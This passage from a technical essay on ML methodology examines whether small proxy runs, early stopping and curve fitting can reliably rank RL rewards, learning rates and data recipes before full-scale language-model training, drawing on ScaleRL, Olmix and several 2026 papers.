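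*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) has a more encouraging result. LoRA uses fewer resources than full finetuning because it trains small added matrices instead of the full model, and its rank sets their size. In RL with verifiable rewards, the best learning rate stayed about the same across ranks with the right scaling, and it also suited full finetuning. This shows transfer between ways of training one model, not between model sizes. The paper also found RL more sensitive to the learning rate than supervised fine-tuning. A rate that is too low only slows supervised training, but it substantially reduced the reward in RL.

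Results from preference training suggest that pretraining rules may even change the learning rate in the wrong direction as models grow. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of better and worse answers, without generating new ones. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), the best learning rate doubled from 2 × 10⁻⁶ for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 4 × 10⁻⁶ for one with 3 billion, whereas Zhou and colleagues' pretraining formula gives larger models a lower rate. The best rate also depended on which benchmarks were averaged. All of these studies varied training settings and kept the objective fixed.

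### A reward changes the objective

Changing the learning rate changes the path that training takes toward a fixed goal, while changing the reward changes the goal. If L is the loss and F the outer metric, the two choices are

best learning rate = the η that minimizes L(θ_η)

best reward = the r that maximizes F(θ_r)

Here θ_η is the model trained at learning rate η, and θ_r is the policy trained to maximize reward r. A team tuning a learning rate normally selects on the same kind of loss it trains on, so a larger model that is better at minimizing L is also better by the team's own standard. This may not hold when choosing a reward, because the team trains on r but selects on F. If r is imperfect, a larger policy that is better at maximizing it may have a lower F.

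The data also differ. Two pretraining runs at different widths can train on the same text in the same order, but a larger policy generates different rollouts to train on, even with the same prompts and reward. Kalra and Barkeshli list a fixed dataset among the assumptions behind muP. The theorems about wide networks therefore don't cover a change of reward or training data generated by the policy.

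Learning rates are also easier to search. Both Zhou and colleagues and Kalra and Barkeshli model the loss near its minimum as a quadratic function of log η. Under that model, missing the best rate by a factor of four raises the loss four times as much as missing it by a factor of two, and a small miss raises it very little. A team can therefore try a few rates and interpolate. Interpolation doesn't work for rewards of different kinds, such as a pass/fail test and a judge's rubric, because they don't lie on a common scale. The weight on a length penalty is more like a learning rate in this respect, since nearby weights should give similar policies.

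The analogy holds in two respects. The first is that the best choice can stop changing beyond a small scale, even though performance keeps improving. This could also be true of rewards, but no theory predicts it, so experiments have to establish it.

Reward coefficients, like learning rates, may also transfer only in the right units. Suppose a reward gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0001 per token. In a proxy run, the rollouts in a group average 2,000 tokens and differ by about 1,000, so the penalty separates them by 0.1. In the target run, they average 40,000 tokens and differ by 20,000. The same penalty now separates them by 2, so a short wrong answer can beat a long right one. If the penalty were instead 0.2 times a rollout's length divided by the group's average, it would separate the rollouts by 0.1 in both runs. muP similarly copies a rescaled learning rate instead of the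 raw one.

### Choosing pretraining data with small models

Choosing a reward is more like choosing pretraining data than tuning a learning rate. Changing the data changes what the model learns to predict, the candidate datasets often have no natural order, and developers compare the resulting models on a separate validation set or on benchmarks. The main difference is that pretraining text doesn't depend on the model being trained.

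Wang and colleagues compared 23 data recipes, which included mixes of sources, established web datasets, quality filters and different degrees of deduplication. They ranked the recipes on proxy models with 70 to 125 million parameters and checked the rankings on models of up to 1 billion, tuning the target models separately for each recipe. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

In one test they trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original dataset gave better validation loss and benchmark results at one ordinary learning rate, but the deduplicated version gave better results at a slightly higher one. The ranking changed even though the model's size did not, so a team could have made the wrong choice before scaling anything.

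Wang and colleagues explain such reversals with a Taylor expansion of a single training step. If g is the gradient on the training data, g_val the gradient on the validation data and H the curvature of the validation loss, then one step changes the validation loss by about

Δ ≈ −η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term measures how well the training data move the model in the direction that helps on validation data. The second measures the damage from taking too large a step on a curved loss surface. This second term grows with the square of the learning rate η, so it matters mainly at high learning rates.

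Suppose dataset A has an alignment (g_val · g) of 1.0 and a curvature (gᵀHg) of 40, while dataset B has 0.8 and 10. At η = 0.001, A lowers the loss by 0.00098 and B by 0.0008. At η = 0.02, A lowers it by 0.012 and B by 0.014. A is better below about η = 0.013, and B is better above it.

Wang and colleagues propose training proxy models at a tiny learning rate, where the first term dominates. The rank correlation between each of three small models and a larger target rose from below 0.75 at standard rates to above 0.92 at rates below 10⁻⁴. For one pair, a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters and a Pythia model with 1 billion, it exceeded 0.95. The introduction gives the learning rate for that result as 10⁻⁵ and a figure caption gives 10⁻⁶, but both are in the range the paper recommends. Selection regret also fell. At standard rates, the chosen option could be more than 0.25 worse in validation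 loss when the shortlist was small.

The one-step argument doesn't explain why the order at a tiny learning rate should match the order after full tuning. Wang and colleagues support that claim with a strong correlation in their experiments and a proof for random-feature models, which are much simpler than language models.

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested how small a proxy model can be for choosing the proportions of different kinds of text to train the Olmo 3 models on. Their target models had 1 billion parameters. Proxies with 15 million parameters or more ranked the mixes much as the targets did, with a correlation of about 0.9, but the correlation fell to 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters. So a proxy nearly 70 times smaller than its target can be good enough, but one 1,000 times smaller is much less reliable.

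These correlations look better than those of Wang and colleagues at standard rates, but the two measure different things. *Olmix* describes one standard training configuration for its targets, so it tests whether a ranking under fixed settings carries over to a larger model under fixed settings. Wang and colleagues test whether such a ranking matches the one found when each recipe has its own best settings. They point out that DataDecide, a suite of models that Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025 for studying data choices, uses one configuration for every dataset, so its conclusions may depend on that configuration.

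The *Olmix* procedure might apply quite directly to choosing the proportions of different RL environments, which is one kind of reward choice. It trains three proxy models for each domain plus three more, or 75 models for 24 domains, and fits a curve that predicts performance from the proportions. The fit pools information across runs, which isn't possible when comparing unrelated rewards. But a small policy may learn nothing from an environment that is too hard for it, whereas text from any domain is equally available to every model.

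### Tuning each reward separately

If two datasets can need different learning rates, two rewards probably can too, and RL adds further settings that interact with the reward. The clearest case is the KL penalty. Many RL methods maximize

average reward − β × KL

where KL measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. At the optimum, the policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). With β = 0.5, an output that scores one point more than another gains a factor of e², or about 7, relative to it. If a team doubles the reward and leaves β alone, the factor is e⁴, or about 55. Two rewards on different scales therefore don't get an equal test under the same β. The one with the larger scale lets the policy move further. Dividing advantages by the group's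 standard deviation removes a constant factor of this kind, but at a cost to finely graded rewards.

Training a small model at a tiny learning rate is a less promising way to choose rewards than to choose data. Near the starting policy, a small step on reward r with learning rate η changes the outer metric F by about η times the dot product of the gradients of F and the average reward. A short run at a tiny rate therefore measures whether optimizing the reward initially improves F. It doesn't test what happens once the policy has changed enough to produce different rollouts, which is often where rewards differ most. The measurement is also noisy. A pass rate of 40% on 1,000 problems, with one attempt at each, has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and a policy that has barely changed may not have improved by that much.

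The more direct solution is to tune every candidate. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) is a useful example, although it compares optimizers rather than rewards. It searched for the best GRPO learning rate for each combination of starting model and optimizer, then trained three runs with different seeds at each chosen rate. A team comparing rewards should use the outer metric to pick the settings for each one.

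In the staged search with 64 rewards, trying three KL weights at each of four learning rates would raise the compute for screening to 2.3 million GPU-hours, about 12% of the compute for the full-scale comparison. The search also has to be equally thorough for every reward. If only chance separated the settings, the best of 12 single runs would score about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of four would score only 1.0 above it. A team that tunes its favorite reward more thoroughly than the others will therefore tend to find that its favorite scores best.

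Fixed settings can be reasonable too. The argument for separate tuning assumes that developers tune before the large run, but a developer who can afford only one full-scale RL run may not tune first. If the target run will use an established recipe, the best reward is the one that works best with that recipe, even if another would do better after tuning. Proxy runs should therefore tune the same settings the developer will be able to tune for the target run.

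A team that tunes in proxy runs has to transfer both the reward and its learning rate. If the rate is wrong for the large model, a good reward can lose to a worse one. So when two rewards switch rank between model sizes, the learning rate may be the cause, and a study that used one rate throughout can't rule that out.

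## Can the early part of a run forecast where it ends?

A proxy run can use less compute by keeping the target setup and stopping early. The team then has to predict the rest of the run, usually by fitting a curve to the early scores and extending it. Such forecasts have worked in long RL runs, but mostly when extrapolating to two or three times the compute, on math problems with a pass/fail reward, and after the run had made most of its progress.

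Khatri and colleagues ran the largest test, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. They varied the training algorithm, batch size, rollout length and model, but barely varied the reward.

### The sigmoid curve

Khatri and colleagues model the pass rate R after C GPU-hours of RL as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate before RL and A is the asymptote, the level the curve approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain. B sets how steep the curve is around that point. With B = 1, a run has made 20% of its gain at a quarter of C_mid and 80% at four times C_mid. With B = 2, the figures are 6% and 94%, so a higher B means a slower start and a faster finish.

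Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. The sigmoid approaches this formula when C is much larger than C_mid, but the two curves differ earlier in a run. On the team's longest run, a power law fitted to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave an asymptote of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the run levelled off near 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power-law estimate to 0.74, while the sigmoid gave 0.645 from either starting point.

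The fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training prompts. Scores rise almost in a straight line then, and less stable runs can level off early and later recover. For the remaining points, the program tries asymptotes (A) from 0.45 to 0.80 with 100 values of C_mid, finds the best B for each pair, and keeps the combination with the smallest squared error. Across three runs of the same recipe, A varied by at most ±0.015, so the team treats 0.02 as the margin of error.

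The 1,500-hour cutoff is a problem for low-compute screening. In the staged search with 64 rewards, each proxy run lasted 1,000 GPU-hours, so it would have ended before the first usable data point.

### How far the forecasts reached

The team first compared design choices on a model with 8 billion parameters, in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. It combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, it trained with ScaleRL for up to 100,000 GPU-hours and also applied the recipe to Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters.

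In the second stage, the team fitted each curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 16,000. It extended the longest run's curve from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, and Scout's from 16,000 to 45,000. The later scores stayed close to the extended curves every time.

These tests are easier than they sound because the curves were already flattening when the forecasts began. The published values of B and C_mid are enough to calculate how much of its total gain each run had made by then.

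| Run | Fit ends (GPU-hours) | Forecast ends (GPU-hours) | Share of gain when fit ends | Share of gain when forecast ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard batch | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
| 8 billion parameters, large batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |

The second half of the 100,000-hour run added less than 5% of the total gain. If the pass rate started at 0.2, that is about two percentage points, so a forecast of no further gain would have missed by only about two points. Scout is a somewhat harder test because, under the same assumption, it still had about four points left to gain.

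The runs show that RL can continue smoothly for a very long time, which wasn't obvious beforehand. But a team choosing among candidates needs forecasts from a much earlier point, when the candidates' ranking can still change.

### When curves cross

In this invented example, two training recipes both start from a pass rate of 0.20. Recipe X has A = 0.50, B = 2 and C_mid = 1,000, and recipe Y has A = 0.61, B = 1.5 and C_mid = 4,000. The formula gives the following scores.

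| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.350 | 0.246 |
| 2,000 | 0.440 | 0.307 |
| 4,000 | 0.482 | 0.405 |
| 8,000 | 0.495 | 0.503 |
| 16,000 | 0.499 | 0.564 |

At 2,000 GPU-hours, X leads Y 0.44 to 0.31. The curves cross at about 7,500 GPU-hours, and by 16,000 X trails Y 0.50 to 0.56. A team using successive halving could easily drop Y in an early round.

Between 2,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, X gains about 4 points and Y gains about 10. Y's faster rise would give a team a reason to keep it, even without fitting a curve.

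Khatri and colleagues found crossings of this kind when they changed the batch size and the limit on rollout length. The standard setup uses a batch of 768 rollouts and limits each to about 14,000 tokens.

| Setup | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |

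The larger batch and the longer rollouts each needed more than four times as much compute as the standard setup to reach half of their gain, but both had a higher asymptote. If the pass rate before RL was between 0.1 and 0.4, the fitted values imply that each would overtake the standard setup between 28,000 and 52,000 GPU-hours. The exact point is uncertain because the asymptotes differ by only 0.035 and each has a margin of error of 0.02. A team that ranked these setups by their scores at 4,000 GPU-hours would have chosen the standard one.

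Neither change alters the reward, but a reward that led the policy to write longer solutions could plausibly act like a higher token limit, slowing training at first but improving the final policy.

### Which choices moved the asymptote

Khatri and colleagues recommend choosing first for a high asymptote and then for speed. But whether a choice affected the asymptote depended on the rest of the recipe.

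The clearest case is numerical precision. One program generates the rollouts and another trains on them, and rounding makes the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Calculating the final layer with 32-bit numbers (FP32) reduces this mismatch. Adding this fix to the team's early baseline on the 8-billion-parameter model raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing it from the finished ScaleRL recipe changed little on the same model but made performance worse on Scout. Testing only the finished recipe on the small model would therefore have suggested that the fix was unnecessary.

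The loss function, which turns advantages into parameter updates, also had less effect on the asymptote in the finished recipe than in the early baseline. In the baseline, two newer loss functions, CISPO and GSPO, reached much higher asymptotes than DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In the finished recipe, DAPO and CISPO ended at about the same level and differed mainly in speed, with B at 1.77 for DAPO and 2.01 for CISPO.

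| Choice | Effect in the early baseline | Effect in the finished recipe |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 in the final layer | higher asymptote | little on the small model, better results on Scout |
| CISPO instead of DAPO | higher asymptote | mainly faster |
| Dropping groups with tied rewards | higher asymptote | mainly faster |
| Advantage normalization | little difference | mainly speed |
| Larger batch or longer rollouts | not tested | slower start, higher asymptote |

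All the variants in which the team undid one choice had asymptotes within 0.02 of each other. To compare their speed, the team fixed A at the average asymptote and refitted the curves, so that only B and C_mid could differ.

This refitting is sensible because the three parameters can partly compensate for one another. For example, the team varied the number of rollouts per prompt while holding the total batch constant, and concluded that the curves were essentially the same. The fitted asymptote, A, was 0.585 with 8 rollouts per prompt and 0.610 with 16, a gap slightly larger than the margin of error. But B, which controls the steepness of the rise, fell from 2.44 to 1.92. A lower asymptote with a steeper rise can fit nearly the same scores as a higher asymptote with a gentler rise, so a small difference in A alone is weak evidence that the runs would level off at different scores.

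Some hyperparameters also change the asymptote. With the DAPO loss, raising the upper limit on how far one update can change a token's probability first raised the asymptote and then lowered it, while CISPO gave about the same result across a wide range of limits. Longer runs would therefore not fix a DAPO comparison of two rewards at a limit that suits only one of them.

### Why an early curve doesn't reveal its ceiling

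*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* objects that the asymptote can't be estimated reliably until a run approaches it. Its experiments used small models pretrained on chess games, then trained with RL to solve chess puzzles for a pass/fail reward. Model size and pretraining varied across the experiments, but the reward stayed the same. Most of the RL runs covered only the early part of the curve, where many different asymptotes fit the data.

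The reason is visible in the sigmoid formula. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the formula reduces to approximately

R − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B

Early in a run, a curve with a high asymptote and a late midpoint can give nearly the same scores as one with a low asymptote and an early midpoint. This is because doubling A − R₀ (the gain from the starting score to the asymptote) has nearly the same effect at that stage as dividing C_mid (the compute at the midpoint) by 2^(1/B), where B sets the steepness of the curve.

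The problem persists up to the midpoint. Recipe Y in the invented example has an asymptote of 0.61. A curve with A = 0.80, B = 1.29 and C_mid = 6,650 stays within 0.004 of Y's scores from 1,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The sampling error in the validation score can be about that large, so it would be hard to tell the two curves apart from the data in that range. At 16,000 GPU-hours, Y scores 0.56 and the other curve scores 0.65. If these curves belonged to two rewards, the rewards would look tied in the early scores but differ by nine points at 16,000 GPU-hours.

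The chess project could estimate asymptotes only for its 20-million-parameter models. According to the paper, estimating them for the larger models would have required about ten times as much RL compute per run. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) varied the training curriculum and fitted a different saturating curve to the number of steps a model could look ahead. For the two models furthest from levelling off, its data also left the ceiling uncertain, giving a good lower bound but a poor upper one.

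The forecasts by Khatri and colleagues are consistent with this objection, since their fits used runs that had already made around 90% of their gain. The objection applies more to their first stage of experiments than to the later ones. The standard ScaleRL setup has made about 70% of its gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, and a setup with the larger batch only 37% after 8,000. An asymptote estimated that early should have a much wider margin than 0.02. The three repeated runs don't measure this extra uncertainty because they were longer.

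### Straight-line forecasts

The chess paper avoids estimating the asymptote by fitting a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

R = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a chosen amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, and a line has only two parameters to estimate.

The drawback is that b depends on where in the run the team measures it. For the sigmoid, the slope is

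b = B × ln(10) × (R − R₀)(A − R) / (A − R₀)

which is close to zero at the start, largest halfway up and close to zero again near the asymptote. Two rewards with identical curves apart from C_mid could therefore have very different slopes in the same proxy run. A steep slope may mean that a reward has a high ceiling or only that its run is in the middle of its rise. The chess paper found this effect on its easier puzzles, where the strongest models had unusually low slopes because they had little left to gain.

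Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid and the line in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems in one run and on math plus a smaller set of coding problems in another. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps and continued training to step 350, by which point the runs had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

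The line and the sigmoid were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the math-only run followed the line more closely, while the run with coding problems levelled off and followed the sigmoid better on several benchmarks. Each formula therefore failed on one of the runs, and how well it fit the early steps gave little indication of whether it would fail later.

Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the good early fits. In their simplified model, a policy picks a method for solving the problem and then carries it out, and RL makes it pick working methods more often. They prove that over a limited stretch, both the line and the sigmoid approximate the resulting curve with an error that grows as the square of the stretch's width. The proof uses a single training prompt and several strong assumptions, but it explains why a close fit to the early steps is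 weak evidence about later ones.

This experiment changed the mix of RL environments, which is one kind of reward choice. On the AIME 2024 math competition, the fitted line for the math-and-code run rose 6.6 percentage points per doubling of compute, compared with 3.9 for the math-only run. But the math-and-code run then levelled off, so extending both lines would have exaggerated its advantage. With only two mixes and no report of repeated runs, the experiment can't show how often a forecast picks the better mix.

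### Forecasts on other tasks

Khatri and colleagues measured their curves on a validation set of problems held out from the same collection they trained on. They argue that predictable scaling should be studied on such problems, as is done in pretraining, and leave open how well the results carry over to other tests. They found that runs with small batches stopped improving on separate benchmarks while their validation scores kept rising, so an accurate forecast of the validation score would not have revealed the problem.

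Cheng and colleagues used outside benchmarks from the start. Their forecasts to about twice the compute were reliable on math and on the average across benchmarks, but much less so on coding and planning, where scores were noisier. Averaging hides some of this noise, so a smooth average doesn't mean a team can forecast each skill.

The fitted asymptotes were also unstable on coding. For the math-and-code run on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the same scores gave an asymptote of 0.485 when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they counted training steps. On AIME 2024, the two asymptotes for that run were much closer, at 0.466 and 0.458. For the math-only run, the LiveCodeBench fit gave an asymptote of 1.0, the highest value it allowed, which would mean that training on math alone eventually solves every problem in the set. Cheng and colleagues say that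 such numbers describe the shape of the curve over the fitted range and don't establish a ceiling.

Outside language models, researchers have forecast further ahead. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used small experiments to predict the performance, best division of compute and best hyperparameters of RL runs with up to 100 times as much compute. They did this in two environments, one of them Craftax. They replaced the average score per episode with a variant of Elo, the rating system used in chess, so their result depends partly on a different choice of outer metric.

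This factor is larger than the two or three in the language-model work, and it suggests that RL isn't too erratic for long-range forecasts. But Zheng and colleagues scaled up training under fixed tasks and didn't compare rival rewards. Even with fixed tasks, the best model size in Craftax didn't change steadily in one direction as compute grew, so extending a local trend would sometimes have predicted the wrong size.

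### Runs that break down

A fitted curve can forecast the rest of a run only if training continues to work as it did before. A sigmoid with an asymptote above its starting point always rises, so it cannot describe a decline. In the first stage of the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. A growing share of rollouts hit the token limit before finishing, and performance fell once that share passed 10%. A version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe had the same problem after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

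The share of unfinished rollouts is a useful warning sign that a team can track without extra compute. Under ScaleRL, it stayed below 5% for most of the 8-billion-parameter model's training. On Scout, it stayed below 2% throughout, perhaps because larger models are better at controlling the length of their answers and following an instruction to stop.

Other failures came with less warning. Runs with the GSPO loss sometimes diverged partway through, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this on the smaller model but not on Scout.

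This matters for rewards because a reward affects how long rollouts become. Two rewards could have equally good curves after 4,000 GPU-hours even if one is pushing more and more rollouts toward the token limit. A policy can also learn to exploit a reward late in training, which would also bend the curve downward.

### What it would take to forecast rival rewards

The one direct change of reward that Khatri and colleagues tested was a length penalty. Their standard method interrupts long rollouts at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens and tells the model to give its answer. The alternative dropped these interruptions and reduced the reward for long correct answers by adding

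penalty = (14,000 − length)/2,000 − 1

with the result limited to values between −1 and 0. A correct answer normally earned +1 and a wrong one −1. Under the penalty, a correct answer kept its full reward up to 12,000 tokens, earned 0.5 at 13,000 and earned 0 at 14,000, which was still better than a wrong answer.

After 16,000 GPU-hours, the penalty performed no better than interruptions, and their asymptotes differed by less than the margin of error. A near-tie can't show whether early curves identify the better of two rewards. The team trained on math and code together and found that each subject followed its own predictable curve, but it didn't compare different mixes. The team lists finer-grained rewards and learned verifiers as future work.

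A team that wanted to forecast rival rewards would have to adapt the method to predict a metric separate from the rewards themselves. For math problems with an answer check, the reward and the pass rate measure almost the same thing, so training directly optimizes the quantity being forecast. With a judge's rubric or a learned reward model, the separate metric could rise and then fall as the policy got better at scoring well on an imperfect reward. The team would then need both a formula that allows a peak and enough data to locate it.

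The compute on the horizontal axis should include the compute used to calculate the reward. Otherwise, training with a compute-heavy grader would look faster than it is.

Each reward would also need its own repeated runs. The margin of 0.02 comes from three runs of one recipe with one reward, and a noisy judge could easily produce a wider spread. Estimates of B and C_mid vary too, so the useful comparison is between the rewards' forecast scores at the target run's budget, with an interval around each. A reward with a higher asymptote is the wrong choice if its curve wouldn't overtake the others before the budget runs out.

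The runs would have to be long enough for the curves to bend, which is expensive. If the team from the staged search ran its 64 rewards three times each for 8,000 GPU-hours, it would need

64 × 3 × 8,000 = 1.54 million GPU-hours.

That is eight times as much compute as the first round of screening in the staged search, and 8% of the full comparison. Screening the rewards with less compute and fitting curves only for the best eight would be more realistic, and would take 192,000 GPU-hours, but the screening could then remove a reward that improves slowly at first before its curve was fitted.

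Even 8,000 GPU-hours might be too short if the target run used a larger batch or longer rollouts, because its curve would bend later. The team could fit curves in the smaller setup instead, but they would forecast only how the smaller setup ends. ScaleRL's asymptote was 0.610 in the standard setup and 0.710 on Scout, and more points from the small model's training curve would not have predicted the Scout value.

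Finally, the team would have to check the forecasts by continuing some of the runs, including a few with poor forecasts, since those forecasts may have been too low. If the team continued three runs for each of four rewards, out of the eight, to 16,000 GPU-hours per run, this would add 96,000 GPU-hours.

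## Do rankings hold as the model grows?

A team can also save compute by comparing candidates on a smaller model. To check that ranking, it has to train the large model on several candidates too, whereas it can check a shortened run by continuing it. In one set of such experiments, the best of five training methods at 1.5 billion parameters was the worst at 7 billion. In another, choices that were close to the best on a small model usually stayed close to the best on a larger one. Three RL training sets kept the same order from 4 to 30 billion parameters, but nobody seems to have run such a test on rewards found by automated search.

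### A ranking that reversed

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The experiments varied the training method rather than the reward. Li tried eight methods at the two smallest sizes, but only five at 7 billion:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates correct worked solutions;
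- DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers;
- IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a squared one;
- KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad;
- SimPO, which drops DPO's reference model and adjusts for the length of each answer.

These methods are all offline, meaning they train on a fixed set of answers. The other three are online variants of GRPO, which generate new answers during training.

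| Method | Score at 1.5 billion (%) | Rank | Score at 7 billion (%) | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 1 | 76.4 | 5 | 16 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 2 | 81.4 | 3 | 1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 3 | 80.2 | 4 | 1 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 4 | 83.9 | 2 | 4 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 5 | 85.8 | 1 | 16 |

The squared rank differences sum to 38, so the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 38)/(5 × 24) = −0.9

Only 5 of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation this low. A team that picked SFT because it led at 1.5 billion parameters would get 76.4% at 7 billion instead of 85.8%, a selection regret of 9.4 points.

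An even smaller proxy model would have led to a better choice, but only by luck. At 0.5 billion parameters, IPO led SFT, DPO and KTO by less than 0.7 points, or about nine of the 1,319 test problems. At 7 billion, IPO scored 4.5 points below the best method.

### How much of the reversal is real

Much of the reversal comes from how Li scored the answers. The main results use strict matching, which counts an answer only if the model writes it in the expected format. Li also reports flexible extraction, which accepts a number written in another form. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict matching and 62.9% under flexible extraction, so the strict scores at that size mostly measure formatting.

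Formatting also explains most of the gap between first and last place at 7 billion parameters. SimPO beat SFT by 9.4 points under strict matching but by 0.7 under flexible extraction, where DPO came first with 85.0% and SimPO came fourth. The order at 1.5 billion was the same under both rules. With flexible extraction, the correlation between the two sizes rises to −0.3 and the regret falls to 4.7 points. A random order would produce a correlation that low or lower about a third of the time.

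One part of the reversal holds under both scoring rules. SFT ranked first at 1.5 billion parameters and last at 7 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 75.8% of the problems before this training, so it may have had little left to learn from imitating worked solutions.

Another weakness is the small number of independent runs. Because of a software bug, runs with different seeds saw the training data in the same order and usually gave identical results. Li fixed the bug and retrained the five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. The order stayed the same, but SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, and KTO's three runs ranged from 48.9% to 53.2%. Li didn't repeat the runs at 7 billion, so each score there effectively comes from a single run. The top four methods are one to two and a half points apart, and each score has a sampling error of about one point, so methods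 ranked next to each other could easily swap places.

Li trained the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA but updated all parameters in the main runs at smaller sizes. To test whether this caused the reversal, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways. SFT scored 18.4% with full training and 18.0% with LoRA, and SimPO scored 6.9% with both. This suggests that LoRA wasn't the cause, though the test is weak because that model fails mainly on format. Li also used one learning rate for every method and size, which could have changed the methods' ranking.

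The biggest gap for anyone choosing rewards is that Li ran no online RL at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the overall winner at 1.5 billion, Li's token-level version of GRPO, would have kept its lead. That method scored 58.0% at 1.5 billion but ranked only fifth of eight at 0.5 billion. Li attributes its rise to the larger model producing enough correct solutions to learn from. Another online method, CISPO, reached only 5.2% at 1.5 billion. Khatri and colleagues found CISPO to be one of the best loss functions, so its low score here probably reflects the settings or the implementation.

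Li's project was also small. Its roughly 240 runs took about 235 GPU-hours in total, slightly less than one RL run in *Context-Aware RL*. Li's results show that a ranking can change greatly between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but not how often this happens.

Li also trained 20 offline methods, including DPO, with five seeds each at 1.5 billion parameters. None of the other 19 was significantly better than DPO, so Li concludes that the choice of loss function matters little. But DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. By the formula for the number of runs, five runs per method can reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more, and correcting for 19 comparisons raises that threshold. The best alternative averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, so the test could easily have missed a useful improvement.

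### Choices that stayed close to the best

A team may not need the very best choice. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026; not the Wang group that compared pretraining data) asked whether good choices on a small model remain good enough on a larger one. They split a fixed budget of annotated examples between SFT and RL, varying the share r that went to SFT while keeping each task's reward the same.

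The experiments covered shares of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on Llama and Qwen models, for math, instruction following, summarization and helpfulness. The RL stage usually used DPO. Runs with GRPO on the Llama models showed a similar pattern with somewhat more noise.

Their near-optimal set uses a tolerance ε relative to the best score. If P(N, r) is the score of a model of size N trained with share r, the set is

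S_ε(N) = all r for which P(N, r) ≥ (1 − ε) × (best score at size N)

With ε = 5%, a model whose best score is 80 may lose 4 points. The overlap between a small and a large model is the share of the small model's near-optimal choices that are also near-optimal for the large one:

T = (number of choices in both sets) / (number of choices in the small model's set)

In this invented example, the best share changes with model size but the overlap is perfect.

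| Share for SFT | Small model's score | Large model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 36 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 79 |
| 1 | 37 | 76 |

At a 5% tolerance, the cutoff for the small model is a score of 38, so its near-optimal set is 0.5 and 0.75. The cutoff for the large model is 76, so its set is every share except 0. Both shares in the small model's set are also in the large model's set, and T = 1. A team that used the small model's best share, 0.75, would lose one point on the large model.

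The example also shows a weakness of a relative tolerance. The large model's scores fall short of its best by the same amounts as the small model's, yet its near-optimal set is twice as big, because 5% of 80 is twice 5% of 40. If the set grew to include all five shares, the overlap would be 1 regardless of what the small runs had found. Wang and colleagues found that near-optimal sets usually widened with model size, but they attribute this to the fixed tolerance and don't claim that larger models are less sensitive to the choice.

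In the experiments, the exact best share transferred inconsistently, but near-optimal shares transferred much more reliably. The proposed procedure is to train the smallest model with all five shares, find the range of near-optimal ones and use its midpoint for the large model. On models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the chosen share produced a score within 5% of the large model's best in 94.3% of cases, and within 10% in 97.1%. In tests of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on math and instruction following, the overlap with smaller models remained high.

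These percentages mean little unless we know how well a guess would have done. In three settings, the team compared the shares taken from the small model with an even split, which required no small runs.

| Setting | Tolerance | Near-optimal when chosen on small model | Near-optimal with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
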